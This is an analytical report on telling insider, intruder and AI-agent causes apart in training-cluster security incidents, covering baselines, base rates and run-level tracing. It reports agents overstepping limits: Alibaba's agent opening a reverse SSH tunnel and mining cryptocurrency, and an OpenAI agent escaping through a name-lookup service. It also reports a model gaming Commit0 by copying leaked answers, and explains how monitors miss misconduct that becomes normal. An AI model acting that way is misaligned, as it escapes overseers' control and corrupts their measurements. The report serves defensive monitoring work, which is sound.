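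The new suspect was Brian Kelley, a CIA officer who had helped expose Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow. Somebody had warned the Russians about the Bloch investigation. In CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Kelley recalls that only about seven people at the CIA had known of it, and that investigators "eliminated everybody but me". The process of elimination failed because Hanssen, who had betrayed the investigation, worked at the FBI and was not on the list of suspects.

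The investigators then tested Kelley and misread the results. He passed a lie-detector test, and, according to his lawyer, they took this as a sign that he was a spy skilled enough to beat it. When an FBI agent posing as a Russian officer came to his door and offered him an escape route, Kelley reported the visit the next morning, and they treated that as evidence of his brilliance too. They also found his hand-drawn jogging map of a local park and thought that it marked places for exchanging documents with the Russians. Kelley lived a tenth of a mile from the park, but Hanssen had lived even closer.

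Passing the test should have made investigators less suspicious of Kelley if failing it would have made them more so. To use invented figures, if they had thought him as likely to be guilty as innocent, and 30 per cent of spies and 85 per cent of innocent people pass such a test, his pass should have lowered the chance that he was guilty from 50 to about 26 per cent. If they instead assumed that any guilty Kelley would be an exceptional spy who would pass anything, the result was almost no evidence either way, because an innocent man would probably have passed too.

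The investigators also had a largely correct profile of the spy. They asked Kelley's colleagues whether he talked about diamonds or went to strip clubs, and both details fitted Hanssen, whom the KGB had paid partly in diamonds. In other ways Hanssen was an unlikely suspect. He had six children, attended mass every day and had no problem with drugs, gambling or alcohol, although drinking problems were common among the convicted American spies in the study that Shaw and Sellers cite.

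Eight of the roughly 25 FBI investigators believed Kelley, according to CBS News. Early in 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior agent, urged the Bureau to look for the spy among its own staff, and says he was told that the responsible authority was "99.9 percent sure there was no spy in the FBI". Earl Pitts, an FBI agent already convicted of spying, had told his debriefers that they might want to look at Hanssen. Several senior managers also doubted Kelley's guilt, but the Bureau sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented it as certain.

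David Szady, who ran the investigation, still defended it to CBS News. He argued that the leads had pointed to the CIA and that Hanssen's known oddities would not have identified him as a spy. Hanssen had once hacked into a superior's computer and had paid $75,000 for a home improvement, and Szady asked whether either fact alone would have led anyone to suspect espionage. This is a fair point, since innocent employees might do such things too. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General also accepts that choosing Kelley as the first suspect was understandable, but it criticises the investigators for becoming too committed to that theory to consider others when the evidence failed to appear.

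The FBI's case database held better evidence against Hanssen than his spending. It recorded each user's searches, and Hanssen repeatedly searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians. He had searched for his surname as early as July 1997. An innocent employee might look up his own name once out of curiosity, but would be unlikely to search for those places too. Nobody noticed, because the FBI reviewed search records only after an allegation. In 1999 Hanssen used the same database to find the investigation into his own spying, in which the suspect was a CIA employee. Within a day he had the suspect's real name, and he decided to warn the KGB.

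The CIA suspended Kelley for 21 months, according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. In 2000 the FBI obtained material from a Russian intelligence file, including a 1986 recording of the spy on the telephone. Agents expected to hear Kelley. When they didn't, some suggested that Kelley had used an intermediary, until a colleague recognised Hanssen's voice. Time's *The FBI Spy* also describes a scrap of a plastic rubbish bag with two fingerprints that matched Hanssen's in the FBI's personnel files. The FBI arrested Hanssen in February 2001 and apologised to Kelley five months later, according to The Washington Times (2011).

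### Which evidence could be relied on

In several cases, the decisive evidence was something the culprit couldn't alter or didn't know about. Sharp could reduce how long Ubiquiti kept its logs, but he couldn't change his payment history or the record of the outage at his home. Hanssen never told his Russian handlers his name, but their files contained his fingerprints and a recording of his voice. O'Brien had no way of knowing that the Slack channel was a decoy. By contrast, Sharp himself wrote the ransom note and chose the session names, and Ding's colleague created the false badge records. Investigators should ask who could have changed each record.

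Every culprit had valid credentials, so credentials did little to separate the explanations. A list of everyone with access is a sensible place to start, but the FBI's experience shows how misleading a partial list can be. In a training cluster, a list would be partial if it left out either the engineers or the agents.

Several insiders gave technical excuses for what they had done. The man at KnowBe4 blamed his router, and Sharp called his theft a security drill. Hanssen hacked into his colleagues' computers, then told management about it, saying he had found a security flaw. When specialists later found that he had tried to install password-cracking software, he said he needed it to connect a colour printer. The FBI believed him both times. Most such excuses are probably true, since employees do have trouble with routers and printers, so it would be wrong to treat one as a sign of guilt.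 A better test is whether the excuse explains everything the person did, which the router story did not.

The slowest investigations were slow partly because nobody had looked at records that already existed. Google could have found Ding's uploads in its network logs, and the FBI could have found Hanssen's searches in its database. KnowBe4's software, which monitored for malware in real time, raised an alert at once. The comparison is rough, since malware is far more conspicuous than a document upload or a search. Anyone reviewing all of Google's upload records from 2022 would have had to sort through a great many legitimate uploads.

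| Case | First explanation | What misled | What settled it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubiquiti | An outside hacker | The VPN, the ransom note and the whistleblower story | The home address exposed after an outage, and the VPN payment | 18 days from the first misuse of the key to discovery, then about 12 weeks to the search of Sharp's home |
| KnowBe4 | An outsider on an innocent employee's laptop | A stolen identity and the router story | Further tampering, then the inquiry with Mandiant and the FBI | About 25 minutes to isolate the laptop |
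| Google | An employee keeping evidence of his work | Text copied through a notes application, and a colleague's use of the badge | News of the start-up, then old network logs | About 19 months from the first upload |
| ByteDance | Not public; a bug would be the natural guess | Not public | Not public | One to three months from the first tampering to dismissal |
| Rippling | A spy for Deel, but without proof | Searches for a competitor can be innocent | The search for the decoy channel, then the affidavit | About six months from the start of the scheme |
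| FBI | A spy at the CIA | An incomplete list of suspects, and test results read as guilt | The voice recording and the fingerprints | About 15 years from the first major losses |

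## Learning what normal behaviour looks like and flagging departures

No security team could read every record of activity like Hanssen's searches, so most rely on programs that learn what an account, machine or run normally does and raise an alarm when it does something else. The learned pattern is called a behavioural baseline.

The idea dates from 1980, when Anderson proposed checking for abnormal hours, frequency or volume of use to detect people using someone else's account, as Axelsson (1999) recounts in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned it into a general design. Her system keeps a profile of how each subject, such as a user, normally uses each object, such as a file or a program, and compares new log records with that profile. Denning assumed that anyone exploiting a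 system would have to use it abnormally. Later systems often replace her statistical methods with neural networks, but the steps are much the same.

### From log entries to an alarm

The first step is to choose the unit whose normal behaviour will be learned. In the 3 a.m. example, a server running several hundred sandboxes sent 40 megabytes to an unfamiliar address. If that server usually sends about 900 megabytes in the same hour, give or take 150, another 40 would not stand out. The service account is no better as a unit, because many programs and a dozen engineers use it. A single run may work better, because 40 megabytes might be far more than a run normally sends.

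Next, the team turns the logs into features, which are numbers such as megabytes sent or tool calls made. A detector can detect only what its features measure. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested detectors on a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. The detectors missed thefts of large volumes of data until Canale added a baseline for each account, database table and hour, which caught 29 of the 39.

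The simplest model of normal consists of the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature in past records. The score for a new value x is the number of standard deviations between it and the mean:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose that the 40 megabytes came from one coding run, and that earlier runs of the same task looked like this:

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | This run | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
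| Megabytes sent out | 6 | 4 | 40 | 8.5 |
| Different destinations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Tool calls | 50 | 10 | 45 | −0.5 |

Squaring the three z values and adding them gives the run a score of 73.5, where the average run would score 3. Almost all of it comes from the first row, so the analyst knows where to look. (A more careful formula would allow for features that tend to rise together.)

Then the team sets a threshold. Denning pointed out that no more than 1/d² of the values can lie more than d standard deviations from the mean, however they are distributed. For d = 4 that is 6.25 per cent, or up to 625 alarms a day from 10,000 harmless runs. The true number would usually be lower, but the formula doesn't guarantee that. Many teams therefore choose a threshold based on how many alarms they can review. In Canale's simulation, rules that matched known bad patterns found 73 per cent of attacks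 with 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1 per cent when the limit was 100. A system that combined weak signals about linked accounts, machines and jobs found 65 per cent with one false alarm a day. Canale describes such positive results as best cases, because the simulated company logs everything.

Finally, somebody reviews the alarm. Reviewers often silence alarms that keep turning out to be harmless. Tuning of this kind cut recall, the share of attacks found, by two thirds on types of attack that Canale added after the tuning.

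### A unit's own past and its peers

A baseline can compare a unit with its own past or with similar units. Comparison with the past can detect a change in someone's behaviour, but it doesn't work for a new employee, who has no history, and it misses a bad habit that was there from the start. Hanssen searched for his own name so often that the searches might have become normal for him, though they would still have stood out from his colleagues' searches. But comparison with peers may make a person with an unusual job look suspicious every day.

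Google has used a system based largely on peers since 2018. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Facade*, describe how it learns from ordinary access records alone. The software takes real pairs of an employee and a document, then creates false pairs by shuffling them, so that Alice appears to have opened Bob's document. A neural network learns to tell the real pairs from the shuffled ones. In theory, the resulting scores rank each event by the ratio

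P(action | context) / P(action)

where the context is mainly who the employee works with. Suppose that one in 1,000 document openings at the company involves a certain chip design. If the proportion is one in 20 among chip engineers, the ratio for them is 50. If it is one in 100,000 among payroll staff, their ratio is 0.01, and a payroll manager who opens the file gets a high anomaly score. A document that few people open isn't suspicious in itself.

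Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade on real activity at Google. Fifteen volunteers spent two weeks looking for secrets outside their normal area of work, and the system ranked everyone at the company by how suspicious their week had been. Analysts who audited ten people a day would have found three or four of the fifteen, assuming they recognised the attackers they audited. That is impressive in a workforce of over 100,000, but they would still have missed most of the attackers. The volunteers were probably also easier to find than someone like Ding, who copied material his job gave him access to. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade can't detect theft that looks the same as a person's everyday work. They add that it doesn't apply to service accounts or AI agents, which have no meetings, managers or coworkers to build a context from.

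A single run has hardly any past of its own either, so its baseline has to come from other runs.

### Results on the CERT dataset

Companies seldom publish logs of real insiders, so most researchers use the CERT insider threat dataset, simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon that cover logins, files, email, web browsing and removable devices at an imaginary company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), release r4.2 has 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities, including 7,316 abnormal ones that experts inserted for 70 employees. Release r5.2 has 2,000 employees, 99 of them insiders.

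Several recent detectors are language models. In one common design, researchers write out each day's activity as text and train the model on days without known misuse. The model gives each piece of text a probability, p, based on the pieces before it. The anomaly score is the average of −log p, so less expected text scores higher. A piece with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6.

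Researchers often report F1, a score that combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are true). A perfect detector scores 1. Song, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Confront Insider Threat*, reached 0.894 on release 6.2 with a fine-tuned language model. On release 5.2, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, beat the previous best language-model system by 11.4 percentage points without training a model on the data. Their system could show the model similar moments from the same user's past, which mainly helped the weaker of their two models. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports a lower F1 of 0.675 for identifying insider accounts in release 4.2. These results can't be ranked against each other because the releases and the units differ.

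Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, examined what such a score measures. The study used AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad day above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When each insider's bad days were compared only with the same person's normal days, the full score had an AUROC of 0.684. The AUROC rose to 0.851 when the score left out how well the model predicted profile fields, such as the worker's position and simulated personality. So part of the full score reflected who the worker was. The usual test can barely detect this, because 99.5 per cent of its comparisons are between different people's days.

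Results are likely to be worse outside the simulation. Seven per cent of the employees in r4.2 are malicious, far more than any real company would expect. Alghamdi and colleagues tested only on the logs of insiders, where 46 per cent of the samples were malicious, and they warn that their precision and F1 reflect this selection. The simulated employees are also too predictable. Their normal activity is randomly sampled under fixed assumptions, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real staff are much more varied, so a detector will raise fewer false alarms on CERT than it would at a large company.

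Datasets like CERT commonly leave out network traffic and system calls, according to *Chimera* (2025), and those are among the main telemetry of a training cluster. CERT also contains no chat threads or pull requests, according to *OrgForge-IT* (2026). The *Hybrid* paper calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and treats its result there as evidence that the method generalises, but CERT is simulated, so the method had only moved from one simulation to another.

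Results on real records can be very poor. Canale ran the same kinds of detector on 58 days of LANL login records, which included attacks staged by a team of testers. When limited to ten false alarms a day, the detectors found the testers' activity only once. Some of that failure may come from having only one type of log and no tables linking people to machines, rather than from the switch from simulated to real data.

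### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. The share of alarms that are true is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the share of bad cases that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose a cluster handles 10,000 runs a day and 0.1 per cent of them misbehave. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest gives 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The same detector does even worse on employees, though it would do well if misbehaving runs were common:

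| Population | Bad cases | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 5,000 employees | 1 | 0.9 | 50 | under 2% |
| 10,000 runs | 500 | 450 | 95 | 83% |

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge an alarm. Axelsson illustrated the problem for intrusion detection with a hypothetical small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught all 20 would have to wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2 per cent of its alarms would be true, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about them.

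Cutting false alarms raises the share of alarms that are true far more than catching more bad runs does. In the first row of the table, catching all ten bad runs would raise that share from about 8 to 9 per cent, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent. Growth makes detection harder, because false alarms increase with ordinary activity while the number of analysts may not. In Canale's simulation, a company ten times as large found half the share of its attacks within the same daily limit.

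The third row matters for attribution because nobody knows in advance how often a new model will misbehave, and it could be much more often than engineers steal. If a team pools its alarms about runs and employees, the average will describe neither, so it should count them separately. Separate counts will also help it compare the possible origins of an incident.

The arithmetic overstates the burden in a training cluster because it counts every alarm as a separate piece of work. If a package mirror fails and 100 runs start looking for another source, the team gets 100 false alarms but only has to investigate one cause.

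### Experiments with baselines for agents

Researchers have begun to build baselines from agents' traces. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns from normal runs which sequences of tool calls complete a task. The order can vary harmlessly. For example, an agent advising a patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort may consult either orthopaedics or psychiatry first. The method therefore looks for shorter sequences that stay the same. It reaches an F1 above 0.94, but *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that it needs labelled templates for each scenario. The same paper mentions another detector that wrongly flagged two thirds of harmless activity. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic tests and takes 32 milliseconds per check, which is fast enough to use during a run.

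Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give reasons to distrust such scores. Across eleven evaluations, attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. Abbasi and colleagues built their own detectors and calculated how they would perform if only 2 per cent of runs were hijacked. One detector, which used tool-call counts and features such as run length, had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 but would raise about 12 false alarms for each true one. Its precision was 11.7 per cent against ordinary harmless runs and 3.9 per cent against harmless runs that resembled attacks.

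When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from this detector to simulate unfamiliar tools, its false alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent. No detector they trained on one collection of traces did better than chance on another. An existing monitor did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93. It is a language model that reads the user's request and the agent's actions, and judges whether the latest action pursues a goal the user never set. It may have transferred because it compares actions with the task instead of with past runs. But at a 2 per cent attack rate, fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be true with the open model they tested, so it still has Axelsson's problem.

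These tests all involve agents that an outsider hijacked through prompt injection, so they can't show whether an agent that breaks the rules on its own would be easier or harder to spot.

### How training moves the baseline

A baseline is useful only if future behaviour resembles past behaviour. That holds fairly well for office workers, since Facade performed about as well in the range that mattered a year after its training data ended. But reinforcement learning is meant to change a model's behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) includes a small test of how often models switched software libraries during a coding task at successive checkpoints (saved versions of a model in training). The rate fell from 41 to 22 per cent in one model and from 77 to 59 per cent in another. The samples were small, but a baseline taken from the first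 model's early checkpoint would have been nearly twice the rate at its last one.

Novelty is also a poor warning sign in training, because reinforcement learning depends on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, says an agent's "entire job is to explore", including by taking actions that nobody anticipated. An alarm for any new behaviour would go off for a clever solution as readily as for an escape attempt.

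A more dangerous problem is that misconduct can become normal. Suppose a team flags any action that fewer than 1 per cent of the past week's runs took. If 20 runs in 10,000 scan ports, the team gets 20 alarms. If training then makes scans more common, as happened with out-of-bounds probing at OpenAI, and 300 runs in 10,000 scan ports, the alarms stop even though fifteen times as many runs are scanning. Facade has a similar weakness. Kantchelian and colleagues added copies of the mock attacks to its training data as if they were ordinary work. With four copies, Facade could still find some attacks at a strict threshold, but with 256 it did worse than random guessing. Reinforcement learning could easily produce that many repetitions.

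Reviewers may also drift, checking an agent's work less critically as it proves useful. This was one theme in *Signals in the Noise*, for which Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems outside human control. The paper treats gradual drift as a pattern to watch for, though nobody has yet validated its framework on a real incident.

Runs of one model also change their behaviour together, which makes comparison with peers less reliable. Facade discards an unusual event if several employees with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time. This is sensible for people, because it is harder to corrupt several employees than one, and it cut false alarms for internal web requests more than twentyfold. The reasoning does not hold for agents, because runs of one checkpoint share the same tendencies, so the filter would discard the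 most widespread misconduct. A monitor for agents should group such events into one alarm instead of discarding them.

### Baselines that can cope with training

One remedy is a separate baseline for each task and checkpoint. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes running an agent repeatedly on each class of scenario to learn how much its behaviour varies before calling anything drift. Training already supplies many of these repetitions, but dividing them by task and checkpoint leaves little data for each baseline. If none of 50 runs of a new checkpoint scans a port, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. A fresh baseline also treats whatever the new checkpoint does as normal. The same paper cites a 2025 study in which baselines that adapted over time detected drift faster than fixed thresholds, but misconduct that develops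 slowly can be absorbed into an adaptive baseline. A team that updates its baselines should keep an old one frozen and compare every checkpoint with it.

Fixed limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on what other runs do. Denning's model included some, such as an alarm after ten failed passwords in a short time. DeepSeek's lists of permitted destinations can serve as fixed limits for agents, since a connection to anywhere else is a violation even if every run makes one.

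Limits on amounts are less stable. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that learns limits from an agent's normal runs. The system caught 18 of 20 staged violations, but about half of its false rejections were of runs with unusually long inputs, up to five times the expected length, or unusually long processing times. A model that learns during training to work for longer would keep exceeding such limits. Limits on destinations fail in a different way, because an agent can misuse a route that is open for ordinary work. An agent at OpenAI did this when it reached a public chatbot through the name-lookup service.

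Comparing groups of runs, such as those from different models or versions of a task, can reveal problems that nobody has set a limit for. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool that summarises each action in general terms, places similar actions near one another on a map, and highlights areas where one group is more common than the others. On Commit0, a coding test, one model stood out for reading the project's edit history, from which it was copying answers that the test's makers had left there by mistake. After they removed the history, the model's score fell from 50 to 18.8 per cent. Across three tests, a reviewer using the tool would need to check 6 to 23 times fewer actions to find the first confirmed problem than one sampling at random.

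Zhong and colleagues also compared GPT-5's runs on ordinary coding tasks with its runs on versions it could pass only by cheating. Some actions, such as editing the tests, appeared only in the second group. This result, from one model, gives some support to treating an impossible task as the counterpart of a human stressor.

The method is weaker on misconduct that all the groups share. Four other models also lost about 12 points each without Commit0's history, but only the worst offender had stood out on the map. Zhong and colleagues also stress that many distinctive actions are legitimate differences in strategy. The remedies therefore work best together. Fixed limits cover actions a task never needs, a frozen baseline helps detect slow change, and comparison across runs helps find behaviour that nobody thought to forbid.

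### Unusual activity and its cause

A baseline of normal behaviour can't identify who or what is responsible for a departure from it. A high score may mean that the day was unusual for the worker, that the worker differs from the people in the training data, or that the record contains fields that are hard to predict, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Angdembay writes that "an alert is not evidence of misconduct". Axelsson's calculation sorts everything into intrusions and non-intrusions, but he notes that a detector designed for one kind of intrusion may react to another.

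In *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unauthorised agents on office computers, an AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script in the same way, with the same pattern of connections. They differed only in the remote service they contacted, so a rule based only on behaviour would have to flag both or neither. The study's detector told them apart by recognising the address of a language-model service. That clue may be less useful in a training cluster, where the model often runs on the company's own processors.

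Even the score of 73.5 depended on the assumption that the 40 megabytes came from that run. The firewall had recorded only a server and a shared account. If an engineer's forgotten script had sent the data from the same server, and the monitoring software had attributed it to the run, the score would have been just as high.

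## Matching alarms to the agent run that caused them

To find out whether a run sent the 40 megabytes, an investigator has to join records from several systems, because no single system covers the whole path from the agent's command to the firewall.

An alarm usually covers only the end of that path. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for security analysts, reproduces a July 2026 ticket about a connection to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes an internal machine reachable from the internet. The ticket gives the time to the second, the network addresses and the port numbers, which distinguish the connections a machine has open, but not the program that opened the connection. The analysts wrote that they could not confirm the cause and asked whether the traffic was legitimate, since both ordinary users and attackers use such tunnels.

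### From a firewall entry to a command

For the 3 a.m. alarm, a complete chain of records might look like this:

| Link | Where the record comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network event | Firewall log | At 03:00:12, address 10.0.4.7, port 41822, finished sending 40 megabytes to an unknown address |
| Machine | Address assignment log | 10.0.4.7 belonged to server 31 |
| Process (one running copy of a program) | Operating-system log on server 31 | Process 9134, an upload program, opened port 41822 at 02:59:58 |
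| Sandbox | Operating-system label on the process | Process 9134 ran in sandbox 88 |
| Run | Sandbox service log | Sandbox 88 served run 5127 from 02:51 to 03:07 |
| Tool call | Trace of run 5127 | At 02:59:57 the agent issued a command to send its files to a build service |

The investigator needs information from each row to look up the next. If the operating-system log is missing, for example, the investigator can trace the alarm only as far as server 31, and can't tell which of the several hundred sandboxes there caused it, or whether the cause was a script an engineer left on the server.

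Several ordinary features of a cluster can make it hard to trace an alarm to the run that caused it. When runs share a credential, as they did for OpenAI's package mirror, the credential doesn't show the service which run is using it. Address translation lets many machines or sandboxes share one outward address, and a firewall further out records only that address. The translating device keeps a temporary table of which connection belongs to which machine or sandbox, but that information is lost if nobody saves the table.

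A proxy, a program that makes requests on behalf of others, splits one connection into two. The firewall may then record the proxy as the source, and only the proxy's own log can link the two connections. Alibaba's training system has such a component, called Rocklet, which controls the sandboxes' outgoing traffic.

Short-lived sandboxes add a timing problem. If each sandbox lasted 15 minutes and the system reused addresses immediately, a single address would belong to 96 sandboxes in a day, so an address without an exact time would be almost useless for identifying one.

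The clocks also have to agree. Suppose 300 sandboxes on a server each make a tool call every 30 seconds, so the server handles 10 calls a second. The number of calls that could match an alarm is roughly the call rate times the width of the time window. If the firewall's clock may be wrong by two seconds in either direction, the window is four seconds wide and contains about 40 calls. If the error is at most 10 milliseconds, the window contains 0.2 calls on average, and a match is much stronger evidence. Even perfect clocks don't help when a command starts a program that waits ten minutes before it connects to anything.

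### Identities for runs and tracing for processes

The simplest fix is to give every run its own credential, which expires when the run ends. The package mirror's log then shows which run's credential was used to request a package. But that doesn't prove the run made the request, because another program might have copied the credential.

A team can also attach a run number to each request and have every service copy the number into its log. The number survives address translation and proxies because it travels inside the request. Something outside the sandbox has to add it, or the agent's code could omit or change it. Run numbers help little with connections to servers run by third parties, who won't share their logs.

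*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) is an early argument for agent identifiers and activity logs, partly so that investigators can trace an incident to its source. It adds that investigators may need to combine different agents' logs if one agent continues another's work.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on agent identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers identification, authorisation, delegation of access, logging, and the tracking of data flows, according to Attribit ID's *What NIST's AI Agent Governance Work Means for Your Board*. It has no legal force. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026) reports that NIST plans a demonstration with commercial products, which should lead to a practical guide. The draft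 drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), and NIST is still taking comments. The project is about agents in ordinary companies, which may not need new identities as fast as a training cluster does. DeepSeek's 3 million sandboxes a day would require about 35 new identities every second.

Neither credentials nor run numbers show which process opened a connection. For that, the operating system has to keep a record. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe a tool that does this with eBPF, a technology for running small, safety-checked programs in the core of the operating system. The tool reads the messages between the agent and its model at the point where the agent's software encrypts or decrypts them. It also records which processes the agent starts and which files and connections they open. It then links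 the messages to the actions using three clues:

- **Process lineage.** The tool notes which process started which, so it can follow an action back to the agent through several intermediate programs.
- **Time.** It looks for actions that follow a reply from the model within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text.** It checks whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the action.

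Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a staged prompt injection. They asked an agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, and the agent sent a file of system account details to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, which covered the whole path from opening the page to sending the file. A second language model processed those 37 events and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the task. On three ordinary coding jobs, AgentSight increased the running time by an average of 2.9 per cent.

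That overhead is small, but one staged attack is thin evidence of reliability, and Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that their clues "definitively establish" what caused an action. Two agents working on similar tasks could produce the same file names within half a second of each other. Process lineage is the strongest clue because it doesn't depend on timing or wording. The tool would also need changes for a cluster like Amazon's, where the model runs outside the sandbox. The messages and actions would then be on different machines and would have to be matched by run number. Alibaba's system already has part of what is needed, since a proxy intercepts every request that an agent's sandbox sends to a model, along with the full conversation so far.

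Security teams can draw such links as a provenance graph, which shows which processes, files and network addresses acted on which others, and trace them backwards from the alarm. *SherAgent* (2026), which uses language models for this search, also includes the instructions for a simpler system used as a comparison. The main objective in those instructions is to find how the attacker got in, and the main possibilities listed are file downloads, software exploits, password guessing, remote commands and poisoned supply chains. An agent that acts unprompted fits none of these, so an automated investigator with that list could search a training cluster for an intruder who didn't exist.

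### The alarms at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* describes a case in which Alibaba's researchers followed at least part of such a chain. Their agents worked in a system designed to give each task its own sandbox and each sandbox its own network rules. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

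The researchers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, perhaps a fault in the rules for outgoing traffic or an outside break-in. That was a sensible guess because criminals had mined cryptocurrency on Alibaba's rented servers before. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking Attacks Target Alibaba ECS Instances* describes how they tried to uninstall the preinstalled security software.

A break-in of this kind often leaves other traces. *SecRespond* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate compromised servers, includes two realistic examples. In one, the attacker guesses the administrator's password, installs a mining program, sets up three ways for it to restart, and clears the login log. In the other, the attacker disguises the miner as part of a database program and gives its file a false date. Alibaba's researchers don't say whether they looked for traces like these.

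The violations then recurred at irregular intervals "across multiple runs", which may mean whole training jobs rather than single attempts. The irregular timing counts against a script that starts at a fixed hour, but it doesn't separate the other explanations very well. An intruder may come and go, and a faulty firewall rule may matter only when a program happens to test it. A poisoned package (one in which somebody has hidden harmful code) would act only in the tasks that used it.

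The researchers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system telemetry and the agents' traces. The unusual outgoing traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes, or runs, in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The researchers saw in the model's logs for those episodes that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

In the case the researchers found most striking, the agent set up and used a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Such a tunnel starts from inside a network and lets someone at the other end send traffic back in, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections won't stop it. The researchers also report that the agent mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors assigned to training.

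### Testing for coincidence

How much does it mean that alarms and code-running episodes coincide? Suppose that a server has one sandbox, that code-running episodes fill 20 per cent of the time, and that all 12 alarms fall inside them. (Alibaba didn't publish its own figures.) If the alarms had nothing to do with the episodes, each would have a 20 per cent chance of falling inside one. The chance that all 12 would do so is

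0.2¹² ≈ 0.000000004

or about 4 in a billion.

This calculation assumes the 12 alarms were independent, which they may not have been. If they came in three bursts, each with a single cause, there were only three chances to miss, and the probability is 0.2³, or 1 in 125. Alibaba's first alerts came in a burst, so counting each one separately would have exaggerated the evidence.

The test also fails on a busy server. If there are N sandboxes, and each is independently running code 20 per cent of the time, the share of time when at least one is running code is 1 − 0.8ᴺ. Unrelated alarms will then match some episode or other much more often:

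| Sandboxes on the server | Time with code running in at least one | Chance that all 12 unrelated alarms match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4 in a billion |
| 3 | 49% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 10 | 89% | 26% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 300 sandboxes, an alarm caused by a forgotten backup script would match some agent's episode at any hour of the day. To make the test useful again, investigators have to trace each alarm to its sandbox and check whether that sandbox was running code. The chance that an unrelated alarm matches by coincidence then falls back to 20 per cent.

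Without records that identify the sandbox, a team might search for one that was running code during every alarm. This search produces false matches. With three independent alarms and 300 sandboxes that existed throughout, each with a 0.008 chance of running code during all three, about 300 × 0.008 = 2.4 sandboxes would match by luck.

A team can avoid some of these assumptions by estimating the chance from its own records. It shifts all the alarm times by the same random amount, counts how many still fall inside episodes, and repeats this a thousand times. Shifting the alarms together preserves any bursts. If only three of the thousand shifted sets match as well as the real one, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. On the server with 300 sandboxes, nearly every shifted set would match perfectly, so the team would know that the real match was not evidence of a link between the alarms and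 the episodes.

The figure of 4 in a billion is the chance of so good a match if the alarms and episodes were unrelated, not the probability that the agent is innocent. The two can be related in several ways even if the agent is innocent. A program that sends a report to its supplier whenever an agent's code crashes would produce alarms that match the episodes perfectly, and so would a poisoned package.

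Alibaba's researchers don't report the number of alarms, the share of time that the episodes filled, or whether they matched alarms to individual sandboxes or only to servers. Their system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so a match to a server alone might have been very weak evidence. The commands in the model's logs are better evidence than the timing because they link the agent's actions to the traffic.

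### What the commands can prove

By the researchers' account, the agent was the immediate actor if its own commands opened the connections. Their statement that the agent "established and used" the tunnel most naturally means that they did. But the researchers also write, more loosely, that the agent started the steps that "led to" the network activity. That would also be true if the agent had installed a poisoned package and the package's code had opened the connections, in which case the code would have been the immediate actor.

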